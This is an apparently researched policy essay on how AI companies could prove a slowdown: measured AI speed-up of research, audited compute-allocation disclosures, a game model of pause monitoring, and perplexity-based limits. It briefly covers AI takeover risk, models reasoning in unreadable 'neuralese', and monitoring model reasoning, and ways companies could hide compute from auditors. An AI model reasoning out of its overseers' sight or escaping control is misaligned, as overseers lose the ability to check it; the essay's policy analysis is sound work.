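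METR used a different approach at Anthropic in the autumn, measuring how fast the company's models were improving and then judging how much of the acceleration was due to AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

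This is much better evidence about research than a count of lines of code. METR also had access to staffing data, employee surveys and about fifteen interviews, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). But outsiders can't check the reasoning. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. A company may therefore have to choose between proving how much AI speeds up its research and keeping the methods behind that speed-up secret.

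Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be multiplying research labour if progress has doubled. Training compute isn't growing faster, so better methods must be arriving more than twice as fast, and she allows for a factor of 2 to 3. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times. Easy improvements also run out sooner when progress is faster, so she puts the current multiplier at perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiplier of about twelve.

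By contrast, Greenblatt's formula requires only about 3.5 times as much labour to double research speed. Most of the difference comes from Cotra's extra steps for training compute and for improvements that get harder to find. Her estimate is very uncertain, as she says, but if AI does make each researcher ten times as fast, a company could move nine out of ten researchers to other work and still have at least as much research labour as it had before AI began to help.

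A company's own summary of its speed-up can also mislead. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. Anyone relying on such a number also needs the range.

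### When staffing figures are still useful

Staffing figures remain useful as long as AI depends on human judgment. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic has tested Claude's judgment by asking it to choose the next step in real research sessions. In 129 cases where a researcher had taken a wrong turn, another copy of Claude judged Mythos Preview's choice better than the researcher's 64% of the time. In cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time.

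For now, which people a company moves matters more than how many. If a company moved the hundred or so people who led its last few training runs onto security work for six months, and an auditor confirmed both the list and the work, a rival could reasonably believe that the company had given up something valuable. A total headcount would be far less convincing. Recruitment can also be a warning sign. A company that claims to have slowed down but is hiring hundreds of pre-training specialists would need to explain why.

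Staff numbers won't be useful evidence for long if the Superhuman AI Researcher arrives in 2027, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect unless developers slow down substantially. Scher points out that once AI can do the research, a project needs only compute, and that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than people.

Until then, a company that reports a cut in research staff should also report how much research its AI agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) includes a similar measure, which compares the use of AI agents inside the company with the cost of human labour. This puts people and AI on one scale, but a measure based on cost can hide growth in AI labour if the same work keeps getting cheaper. A better disclosure would be the number of chip-hours agents spend on capabilities research each quarter and the names of the models they run on. An auditor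 could collect this from the company's compute records. Scher expects close monitoring of AI systems to raise fewer legal and ethical objections than close monitoring of employees.

If a company halved its research staff while its AI agents used the same models and no more chip-hours than before, it would almost certainly have less research labour. But if the agents had used twice as many chip-hours or switched to a much better model, a rival couldn't tell from the staffing figures whether the company had slowed down.

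## How computing power is divided between research and customers

A frontier developer uses the same chips to train models, test new methods, run the AI agents that help its researchers, and answer its customers. If it moved most of its research chips to serving customers, all research that needs chips would slow down, whether done by people or AI agents. A report on how a company divides its compute therefore covers work that training-run schedules and staffing figures leave out.

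In November 2026 Larsen and Dean described in detail how a company could report its division of computing power between research and customers and have an outsider check the report. The AI Futures Project calls this a verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes compute allocation as a public measure, along with how much AI research AI systems do and how well people oversee AI agents. Anthropic published a snapshot of all three measures within the company, and expects the numbers to change if developers agree to slow down together.

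### From a log of jobs to a published account

The company starts by logging every job that runs on its chips. For each job, it records the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and who ran it. For research jobs, it also records the code and data used, the agent that started the job (if one did), and any further jobs that the job started. With these links, an auditor who finds a small coding job can see whether it launched fifty experiments.

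When customers use a model, the log also records whether the output was later used for training. Some customers have contracts under which the company keeps no copy of their conversations. Their log entries would contain token counts but no transcripts, so an auditor would have less to check.

Next, the company converts its chip-hours into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100, because newer chips do more work per hour. Suppose it has 100,000 H100s and 50,000 newer chips, each worth 2.5 H100s. If research uses all the newer chips and none of the H100s, it takes a third of the chips but 56% of the compute. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their conversion ratios, since a different ratio would change research's share of the compute.

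AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company also estimates its idle compute, which includes spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that it hasn't started using. It needs this figure because the hours for all uses, including idle time, have to add up to the number of chips times the hours in the period. A site with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours in two weeks. If 7% of them are idle, that is about 2.4 million, not far below the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported for training V3. An auditor therefore has to check the idle figure as carefully as the others.

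The company might publish the result every two weeks, with its methods, its estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use. The sample is meant to catch the most important mistake, capabilities work under another label. If a tenth of the compute in the sampled group is mislabelled, there is only about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) that the sample contains no mislabelled projects. If 2% is mislabelled, a single report would include none more than half the time, but three months of reports would probably include at least one. Readers would still have to recognise the mislabelled work from a short description.

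Larsen and Dean want the company to publish the figures through a channel that carries penalties for false statements. They would start with the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later move to financial reports or a dedicated regulation. They expect that chief executives and boards would then check the figures much more carefully themselves, to be sure they weren't lying. An outside auditor would then verify the report.

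### A cut from 66% to 20%

Larsen and Dean illustrate the disclosure with two invented reports, one from a company at full speed and one from the same company after it has slowed down:

| Use of compute | Full speed | Slowed down |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
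| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Capabilities research and the customer traffic used for training together fall from 66% to 20%. Most of the compute this frees goes to customers.

The example's full-speed figures are plausible. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's accounts for 2026, in which at least 73% of compute spending was for uses other than serving paying customers, compared with 79% in the example. Some of that 73% may be for safety work or free users rather than capabilities research.

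A rival should look first at the total compute used for capabilities research. The safety figure is easier to advertise, but a company can raise it without slowing down. In Gan's model, extra compute for safety can come from either serving customers or capabilities research, and if it all comes from serving customers, every new capability still arrives on its original date. In a scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the model estimates that this shift lowers the chance to 51%. If that is roughly right, the shift would be well worth making, but it would not be evidence that the company had slowed down.

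IFP, a think tank, also wants to move resources from AI research to customers and new applications, but only if automated AI research passes a threshold of severe risk. A company following this plan in good faith could therefore spend years reporting a split similar to that of a company developing AI at full speed. A rival would need to know which plan the company had adopted before treating a high research share as a broken promise.

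### Which jobs count as capabilities work

Larsen and Dean count any job that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but they admit that they can't define this crisply. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that a law or a voluntary commitment could use. They want a list of activities that, if limited, would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies relabeled their work to get around the limits. They also want experts to agree on how to classify a job, even if they disagree about how much it helps.

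The simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one, because companies should be able to use their remaining compute to improve safety, and because serving customers spreads power and knowledge of what the models can do. They would exclude what they call narrow safety activities and narrow product development. If these exclusions prove too hard to judge, they would drop one or both and count the work as capabilities work, because they would rather include a harmless job than miss one that speeds up progress.

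Some jobs would test these exclusions. For example, a safety team might train a large model to admit when it hasn't finished a task. This also makes the model more useful to the company's own researchers, so the job counts as capabilities work under Larsen and Dean's rule. A company close to its cap would have to weigh the safety job against ordinary capabilities research, and might well drop it.

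Product work is hard to classify for a similar reason. Adapting a finished model to fill in one hospital's forms seems useful only to that hospital, but researchers could use a tool that lets the model work unsupervised for a week on their own projects. The same team might build both and log both as product development, so an auditor would have to ask who else could use each one.

A customer's coding session isn't research when it happens, but Larsen and Dean add its compute to the capabilities total if the company later trains on the session or a paraphrase of it. If that training happens a month later, the company might have to correct a report it has already published.

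A rival needs a consistent definition of capabilities work more than a perfect one. If a company counts too many jobs as capabilities work but counts them the same way each time, a large fall in the total is still evidence of a slowdown. If it changes the definition partway through, the total can fall when nothing else has changed. A company that changes its definition should therefore publish totals under both the old and new definitions for a few months.

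Westover and Sheffield also think it matters little how the definition treats jobs that use very little compute. The choice barely affects the percentages, but it matters more for progress, because many innovations came from experiments on fewer than eight H100s. At a company with a million chips, eight chips are 0.0008% of the total, and no realistic cap would stop an experiment of that size. A cap can only limit how many such experiments run at once and how much AI labour goes into designing them.

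A temporary pause in which all compute serves customers would avoid most of these disputes, because an auditor could object to any internal research job without deciding whether it was really about safety. Lifland and colleagues list a pause first among their options because it is the simplest to enforce. However, it would also stop safety research that needs chips.

### Why other promises need the same records

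Lifland argues that almost every pacing rule short of switching off the chips needs verified compute records, including rules that don't mention compute, because a company can break nearly any such rule using unmonitored chips.

To verify a waiting period, an auditor must look for the new model among internal jobs, be able to tell those jobs from customers' jobs, and rule out that the company is getting the same research help through a public service, its own or a competitor's. If a company needs approval before each large training run, someone has to know that none of its data centres is running an unapproved one.

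Rules about safeguards can also limit compute, even though they tell a company how to develop AI and not how much compute to use. If a company fails to meet them, the obvious response for a regulator is to stop some of its training until it does. Larsen and Dean add that a safeguard slows a company down only if it makes the company use its resources less efficiently. For example, a company might give up "neuralese", in which a model reasons in strings of numbers that people can't read. If neuralese works better, the company has a reason to keep using it on some of its chips and leave those chips out of its reports.

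This is a strong argument for keeping the log and letting an auditor see it, but a weaker one for publishing the percentages. To confirm a 14-day wait, an auditor needs to know which model ran where and when. The auditor could then announce only whether the company had kept its promise. Lifland agrees that public disclosure isn't strictly necessary, and he has only medium confidence in his overall argument. Rivals would probably still prefer the percentages, since they would learn nothing from an auditor's yes or no about research the promise didn't cover.

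### How accurate the account could be

Larsen and Dean don't think their basic version is robust enough to verify a slowdown. Companies would be under heavy pressure to report low figures, and staff might start to optimize for the measure instead of its purpose, even without anyone lying. Here they worry most about compute left outside the audited pool and capabilities work that is mislabeled, and they recommend that each report explicitly state that neither has occurred. They also accept that executives might deceive the auditor, or that people inside the company might act without the leadership's knowledge.

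With further auditing measures, they estimate that the error could stay near 6% even under this pressure, though nobody has yet built such a system. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a reported 20% could really be 26%, which is still far enough below 66% for a rival to be confident that a large cut had happened. But a reported cut from 66% to 60% would prove almost nothing, and a company that reported 5%, the strictest cap that Lifland and colleagues consider, might really be using 11%.

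Checking on a government would be harder still. David (in Somerville), a self-described non-expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026) that a treaty to pause training today would probably require shutting down the data centres, with inspectors and satellites to check. Companies can start voluntarily with their own logs. Larsen and Dean hope that one company's example would encourage others, and that any later regulation would be quicker to write if companies had already tested the process.

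### A smaller share of a growing total

A company's share of compute for research can fall while the amount rises. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute, cuts its capabilities share from 66% to 20%, and doubles its total every six months, as Gan assumes. Its research compute falls from 66 units to 20, but climbs back to 40 after six months and 80 after a year. It passes the original amount after:

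6 months × log₂(66/20) ≈ 10.3 months

If compute only triples each year, the figure Kwa uses, this takes about 13 months. A lack of money probably won't prevent it. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson concludes from Anthropic's expansion that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute.

The cut still has an effect after those ten months, because without it the company would have had 3.3 times as much research compute at every date. The company reaches each level of research compute about ten months later than it otherwise would have.

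How much this slows research depends on how strongly research responds to compute. Gan assumes that, for a given level of AI capability:

pace of research ∝ (research share × total compute)^ε, with ε = 1/2

If the pace of research grows with the square root of the computing power devoted to it, halving research's share cuts the pace to about 71% of its previous level, and reducing the share from 66% to 20% cuts it at first to about 55% (√(20/66)). *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a company with 3.5 times as much computing power does research about 1.9 times as fast, which is also close to a square-root relationship.

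The square root may understate the effect of a cap once AI does most of the research. If the AI agents doing research run on the same chips as the experiments, a cap reduces both labour and compute, the two inputs in Greenblatt's formula. In the extreme case where agents do all the work and their output falls in proportion to their compute, the cut would lower the pace to about 30%. Research compute would still return to its original amount after 10.3 months, whatever the exponent.

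Gan's equations offer a partial check on the AI Futures Project's rough model estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing top human experts in every scientific field. Research capacity doubles every 12 months, because it grows with the square root of compute. If a 15% cap applies from the start and the company previously gave 66% of its compute to research, the journey takes:

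12 × log₂(1 + (2^(18/12) − 1)/√(15/66)) ≈ 27 months

That is a delay of about nine months, or about seven if research began at 50% of compute, as Gan assumes. A year therefore looks reasonable, if slightly high. But Gan took the 18 months from the AI Futures Project, so the check is not independent. Larsen and Dean think even a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the time to put a more durable policy in place.

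To hold research compute constant, a cap on research's share of computing power would have to tighten as the company's total grew. If the total doubled every six months, a 20% cap would have to fall to 10% after six months, 5% after a year and 2.5% after eighteen months. At that point, an error of six percentage points in measuring the share would be more than twice the cap. A limit on total research chip-hours would be simpler to state, though the auditor would still need to measure them accurately.

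A company should therefore publish its total compute along with the percentages. Otherwise a rival could see the same 20% in every report for a year while research compute quadrupled. Outsiders' estimates of chip stocks are only a rough substitute. The top of Epoch AI's range for OpenAI is nearly 1.8 times the bottom, a difference equal to about five months of growth at that rate.

### Chips that can return to research

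Suppose the company lifts its cap after a year, when it has 400 units of compute and uses 80 for research. If it restores the old 66% share, research gets 264 units, more than three times as much as the day before and four times as much as before the cap. Under the square-root assumption, the pace would immediately rise by a factor of about 1.8. This is a compute overhang, and it would add to any software overhang.

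It is uncertain how quickly a company could move computing power from customers back to research. Gan quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it divides among research, model development, customers and internal use. But Anthropic also warns there that if its needs change, some of its infrastructure may suit them poorly. Data centres built to serve customers during a slowdown might not be ideal for large training runs.

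Customers would be another obstacle to restoring the old split. In this example, they would have grown used to 52% of the company's compute, and their share would fall to 21%. The company would have to serve them with 60% less compute almost overnight, so they would probably face higher prices or tighter limits on use. A rival could notice that without seeing internal records. A gradual return would be harder to notice, which is a reason to keep publishing reports after the cap ends.

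### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock*, another paper by Gan, calculates how growing compute affects a pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. Both stop capabilities research, continue safety research and keep adding chips. The leader worries that the follower will secretly resume capabilities research, and wants to know how long the follower would then take to catch up.

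At the start of the pause the answer is 12 months, twice the follower's lag. The follower gets about 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas, and has less to learn from them as it gets closer. As the pause goes on and both countries' compute grows, the time shrinks:

| Months into the pause | Time for the follower to catch up (months) | Monitoring needed (expected findings per month) |
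|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 |

Although the gap between the countries' best models stays the same throughout, inspectors who needed ten months to discover a secret programme would be fast enough on the first day but too slow a year later.

The monitoring column comes from a simple game. Let C be what a country gains by keeping the agreement, T what it gains by cheating without a response, and R what each country gets from an open race. Inspectors discover cheating at an average rate of m findings per month, so a cheat escapes notice for w months with probability e^(−mw). If the cheat is caught, the race resumes. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile if:

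C ≥ R + (T − R) × e^(−mw)

The paper sets C at 2.5, T at 3.2 and R at 1.0. The condition then becomes m ≥ 0.383/w, so a shorter catch-up time requires more monitoring. Each country gains 1.5 more from cooperation than from a race (2.5 − 1.0), and monitoring subtracts 27m from that gain, so neither will accept m above about 0.0556. The follower's catch-up time must therefore be at least 6.89 months, and it falls below that at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after this date, but the burden of monitoring would exceed the gain from the agreement.

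Even before month 18.9, this kind of deterrence is fairly weak. With the minimum monitoring, cheating would still succeed 68% of the time, and the agreement holds only because the risk of being caught makes cheating no better than complying. A government that wanted to be reasonably sure nobody could cheat successfully would need much more monitoring.

The window shrinks because compute grows, but the date it closes depends on chosen inputs. The model assumes that compute doubles every six months, that research scales with the square root of compute, and that the leader could also cheat but would need a fixed 12 months to gain a decisive advantage. Gan says no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control, which determine C, T and R. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it prevents an agreement from the start. Cooperation ends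 at month 10.9 if either a country needs two months to restart its research after discovering a breach or compute doubles every three months.

The game also treats a temporary lead as decisive. In the same simulation, a follower that cheated from the first day would overtake the paused leader, but the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top experts. If only that final milestone mattered, the follower would gain much less from this kind of cheating.

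The follower in this example is also unusually weak. Its own research matches what the leader could do with 1.7% of the leader's compute. Parrack puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, which would put China at 11% of the American level. The square root of 11% is about a third, so China's own research would run at about a third of the American pace. In Gan's variants, cooperation ends at month 8.0 if the follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's pace, and at month 2.5 if it runs at 42%. If Parrack's ratio is a fair guide to research capacity, cooperation would therefore end within eight months.

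Cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts longer, until month 25.5, if the follower also has to match the leader's safety research and inspectors can verify this. That is still much shorter than the five-year pause in the AI Futures Project's Plan A, its proposed agreement between the United States and China. A pause of that length would need much cheaper monitoring or limits on the growth of compute.

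A leader whose rival hasn't agreed to slow down can still gain from reallocating its compute. In the model, the chance of a global catastrophe in an open race is 80%. It falls to 41% if the leader gives 5% of its compute to capabilities research and 25% to safety. Making the leader's researchers use an older AI model raises the chance to 87%, because this slows the leader most near the end and lets the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. These results assume that the danger ends once either country finishes. If the follower continues afterwards, the chance of catastrophe is 86% even with the reallocation.

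Gan's model describes countries, so its numbers shouldn't be applied directly to OpenAI or Anthropic. But the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and in the model close rivals have the least time to respond. At the start of a pause, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months if it had as much compute as the leader and learned nothing from it. Such rivals could not begin an agreement at the original monitoring cost, but they could at half that cost. Companies that already log their computing jobs could probably monitor each other more cheaply than governments starting from nothing. A report every two weeks would be frequent enough for a four-month window if the auditor could resolve a suspicious entry in weeks.

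## Measures of algorithmic progress

Even accurate compute records don't show how much capability a company gets from each chip-hour. Algorithmic progress means better methods or data that yield the same capability from less compute, or more capability from the same compute. A company could disclose a number for this too, but people use at least three different measures, and one of them combines the effects of better methods and bigger training runs.

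### What each measure holds constant

One way to measure algorithmic progress is to pick a level of performance, such as a test score, and work out each year how much compute a developer needs to reach it. If that amount falls from 9 × 10²⁴ operations to 3 × 10²⁴, the methods have become three times as efficient.

A company can also train one model with last year's methods and another with this year's, using the same amount of compute, measured in operations, for both, and compare their pre-training loss. The loss is the average error a model makes when it predicts text, so lower is better.

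The third measure is the lowest pre-training loss over time, which OpenAI and Anthropic have recently published. A company plots the loss of each new model against the model's date.

| Measure | What stays constant | What can change the number |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed for a fixed result | The result | Methods and data |
| Loss at fixed compute | Compute | Methods and data |
| Best loss over time | Only the test text | Methods, data and the size of the run |

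The first two measures come from the same pair of curves. If a company plots loss against compute for last year's methods and for this year's, the new curve lies below the old one. The vertical gap is the improvement at fixed compute, and the horizontal gap is the compute saved at a fixed loss. The horizontal gap is easier to use because it is the efficiency term in the formula for effective compute.

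If the fixed result is a test score, the saving also depends on the test and on where the training data came from. Epoch AI notes that Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests after training on a sixth as many tokens. Some of that saving came from better methods and some from training on another model's outputs, and the total doesn't show how much came from each.

### How fast methods have improved

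The standard historical estimate comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which covers more than 200 results on text-prediction tests between 2012 and 2023. Ho and colleagues fitted formulas that predict a model's loss from its size, training data and year, and attributed the effect of the year to better methods. They found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months (95% interval: 5 to 14 months). Efficiency therefore rose about 2.8-fold a year (range: 1.8 to 5.3).

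Figures for 2026 are higher but much less reliable. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold efficiency gains a year inside AI companies. Cotra estimates that better methods now arrive two to three times as fast as before. If efficiency used to triple each year, it would now grow by a factor of 9 to 27 a year (3² to 3³). The rumoured figure is near the bottom of that range, but neither is a direct measurement.

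Davidson also guesses how a company would calculate its efficiency gain, using invented numbers. The company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. It works out from the loss curve of its 2025 methods that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so the new methods are about 3.3 times as efficient. A company that keeps good records of its smaller runs could probably do this without training anything new.

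### Why there is no single rate

The answer also depends on the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach and colleagues, started from the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues' work implies for 2012 to 2023. Gundlach's team removed important innovations from small models one at a time to measure each one's contribution. Together, these innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and adding others from the wider literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

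Most of the rest came from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which saves more compute in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, the transformer's advantage grew by a factor of about 2.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. By extrapolating this trend to large models, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain. They concluded that small models had improved far more slowly than people thought.

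An efficiency figure means little unless the company also gives the scale at which it applies. Since May 2024, programmers have competed in a public contest to train a 124-million-parameter model to a fixed loss, but the model is too small for the results to be a good guide to the rate of progress at the frontier. A company that quoted only its small-scale gains could make its progress look slower than it is.

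Davidson's example shows how to correct for this when compute isn't growing. The company trains a model with its 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ operations, the 2025 amount. The old methods would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match it, so the gain at fixed compute is 2.5 times instead of 3.3. He thinks the real correction is usually small, because companies probably compare their methods every few months, and compute grows much less in that time than it did between 2012 and 2023. This seems right to me only for ordinary improvements, since a change as large as the one from LSTMs to transformers could still produce a big gap within a year.

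### Frozen compute and rising efficiency

If a company freezes its largest run at 10²⁶ operations while its methods triple in efficiency each year, its effective compute still grows:

after one year: 10²⁶ × 3 = 3 × 10²⁶

after two years: 10²⁶ × 3² = 9 × 10²⁶

The growth over two years would be 3.3- to 28-fold using the range from Ho and colleagues, and about 6-fold using Davidson's illustrative rate of 2.5 times a year.

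The freeze does slow the company down, but the effect is smaller when methods improve faster. If physical compute had kept growing fourfold a year while methods improved threefold, effective compute would have grown 12-fold in one year and 144-fold in two. With physical compute frozen, effective compute doubles about 44% as often as it would without the freeze (log 3 ÷ log 12). If methods now improve ninefold a year, that figure rises to about 61% (log 9 ÷ log 36).

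These figures assume that researchers keep finding better methods at the same rate, which is plausible only if the freeze leaves them enough compute for experiments.

### OpenAI's graph

Companies used to keep their pre-training loss secret. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released the figures for his company's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it.

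Perplexity is another way to express the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester checks what probability the model gave to each correct word before seeing it. Say the model gave "really" a probability of 1/2, "like" 1/4 and "chocolate" 1/8. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

loss = (ln 2 + ln 4 + ln 8) / 3 = ln 4 ≈ 1.39

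perplexity = e^loss = 4

A perplexity of 4 means the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. OpenAI's graph shows the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main values. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In plain perplexity, that is a fall from 2.7 to 2.1. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where perplexity reaches about 2 and the model is about as unsure as someone guessing a coin toss.

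Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. They excluded OpenAI's unreleased internal model from this calculation.

A fall in loss over time can come from bigger training runs, so this may not reflect a sudden improvement in OpenAI's methods. A LessWrong user argues in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used compute it already had for larger runs. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had described a model from around March as two years of research coming to fruition. gw doesn't claim to know that this is the full explanation, but thinks any alternative should have to be more convincing.

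The test may also have distorted the curve. OpenAI measured loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the company admits the set is small. He also reports a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in its tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects the graph's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, and so do I, because the recent fall is so large.

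Raschka would like to see the same graph with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help considerably in telling the explanations apart. If models trained after February had much lower losses than earlier models trained with the same compute, the methods had improved. If the new models lay on the old curve, OpenAI had mostly used more compute.

### A common limit on perplexity

Pachocki proposes that companies, as well as publishing their losses, promise not to cross common limits based on perplexity and other measurements until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One example he gives of such a milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's reasoning (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

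If the first limit were 0.70, a company with a model at 0.76 would reach it in under five months at this year's pace, compared with nearly three years at the old pace. Until the model reached the limit, the company could truthfully report that it was below the agreed level of capability without having slowed down. A rival would therefore need to see the curve as well as a statement that the company had kept to the limit.

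Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties that Pachocki himself names. The first is comparing loss across companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's software uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. For example, if two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 990, but one company cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their losses per token are 0.99 and 0.76. The difference of 0.23 is as large as the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs.

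Companies could make the heights of their loss curves comparable by using the same text and dividing the total loss by the number of characters. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could build a shared test set fairly easily. Citing Anthropic's reply, Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that until somebody does, outsiders can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights. The shape is more useful to a rival that wants to know whether a company has changed pace.

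Pachocki's next difficulty is that perplexity is only distantly related to practical abilities. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.70 whether a model can design a pathogen or run a research project. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A company might do better to predict test scores directly. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a simple formula could predict accuracy on several common tests from the training budget, provided that the ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed fixed. But a limit based on predicted scores would have the same problems as the tests themselves.

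Pre-training loss also doesn't measure progress made after pre-training, which is probably the most serious difficulty. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss curve in a reply to Pachocki, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), and stressed that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. If those scores are on the scale of Epoch's index, the difference is about sixteen months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, and a perplexity limit would not have captured any of it.

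Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much progress this leaves out. He predicted the scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, on Epoch's index from each one's base model perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result barely changed when he measured perplexity on web pages instead of code.

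If this holds for frontier companies, a perplexity limit would at most halve their speed, so a year under the limit would gain at most about six months. Ivanov isn't sure it does, especially once a limit is in force. The gain would probably be smaller, because companies that couldn't improve their pre-trained models would put more effort into everything else. Lorica reports that Anthropic has the same worry, and that reinforcement learning brings alignment problems of its own.

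The two kinds of measure already give different results for OpenAI. Techkoll's Swedish article *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that OpenAI's perplexity data break from their earlier trend but two general capability indexes do not. In a lightly reviewed note, METR offers the hypothesis that this gap may arise because models differ in how well they use extra output tokens. A rival that tracked only the indexes would have missed the change in OpenAI's pre-training.

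The last of Pachocki's difficulties is that nobody knows how low the loss can go. Some text is unpredictable however good the model is, so the loss must have a floor above zero. A fall in loss from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38% of the remaining avoidable error if the floor is 0.60, but only 13% if it is 0.30.

### The AI Futures Project's reply

Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version of the proposal, in which companies train no model with a lower perplexity for at least the next few months. They support it, though they prefer other ways to slow down. They aren't much troubled by perplexity's unknown floor or its distance from practical abilities, because these problems only make it hard to choose when to apply a limit, and they think companies should slow down now.

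The group is more worried that today's pre-trained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to turn one into a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the limit. If so, the limit would come too late to serve its main purpose. This worry is a judgement, not a result from the group's takeoff model.

They also doubt that perplexity would be hard for companies to game. A very capable model can still do badly on a particular measure of prediction, so a poor score doesn't prove that a model is weak. Auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities that the score had missed. Even an honest company's new scores would not be comparable with its old ones if it started training its models to predict something other than the next token.

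Larsen and colleagues also worry that the limit would create a software overhang, though a slightly smaller one than a limit on all capabilities would, because companies could still use post-training improvements. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted the build-up of unused methods. They hope that even a flawed standard would give companies something to amend. They also want a third party to judge compliance, which Pachocki's post doesn't provide for.

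### Why companies guard loss at fixed compute

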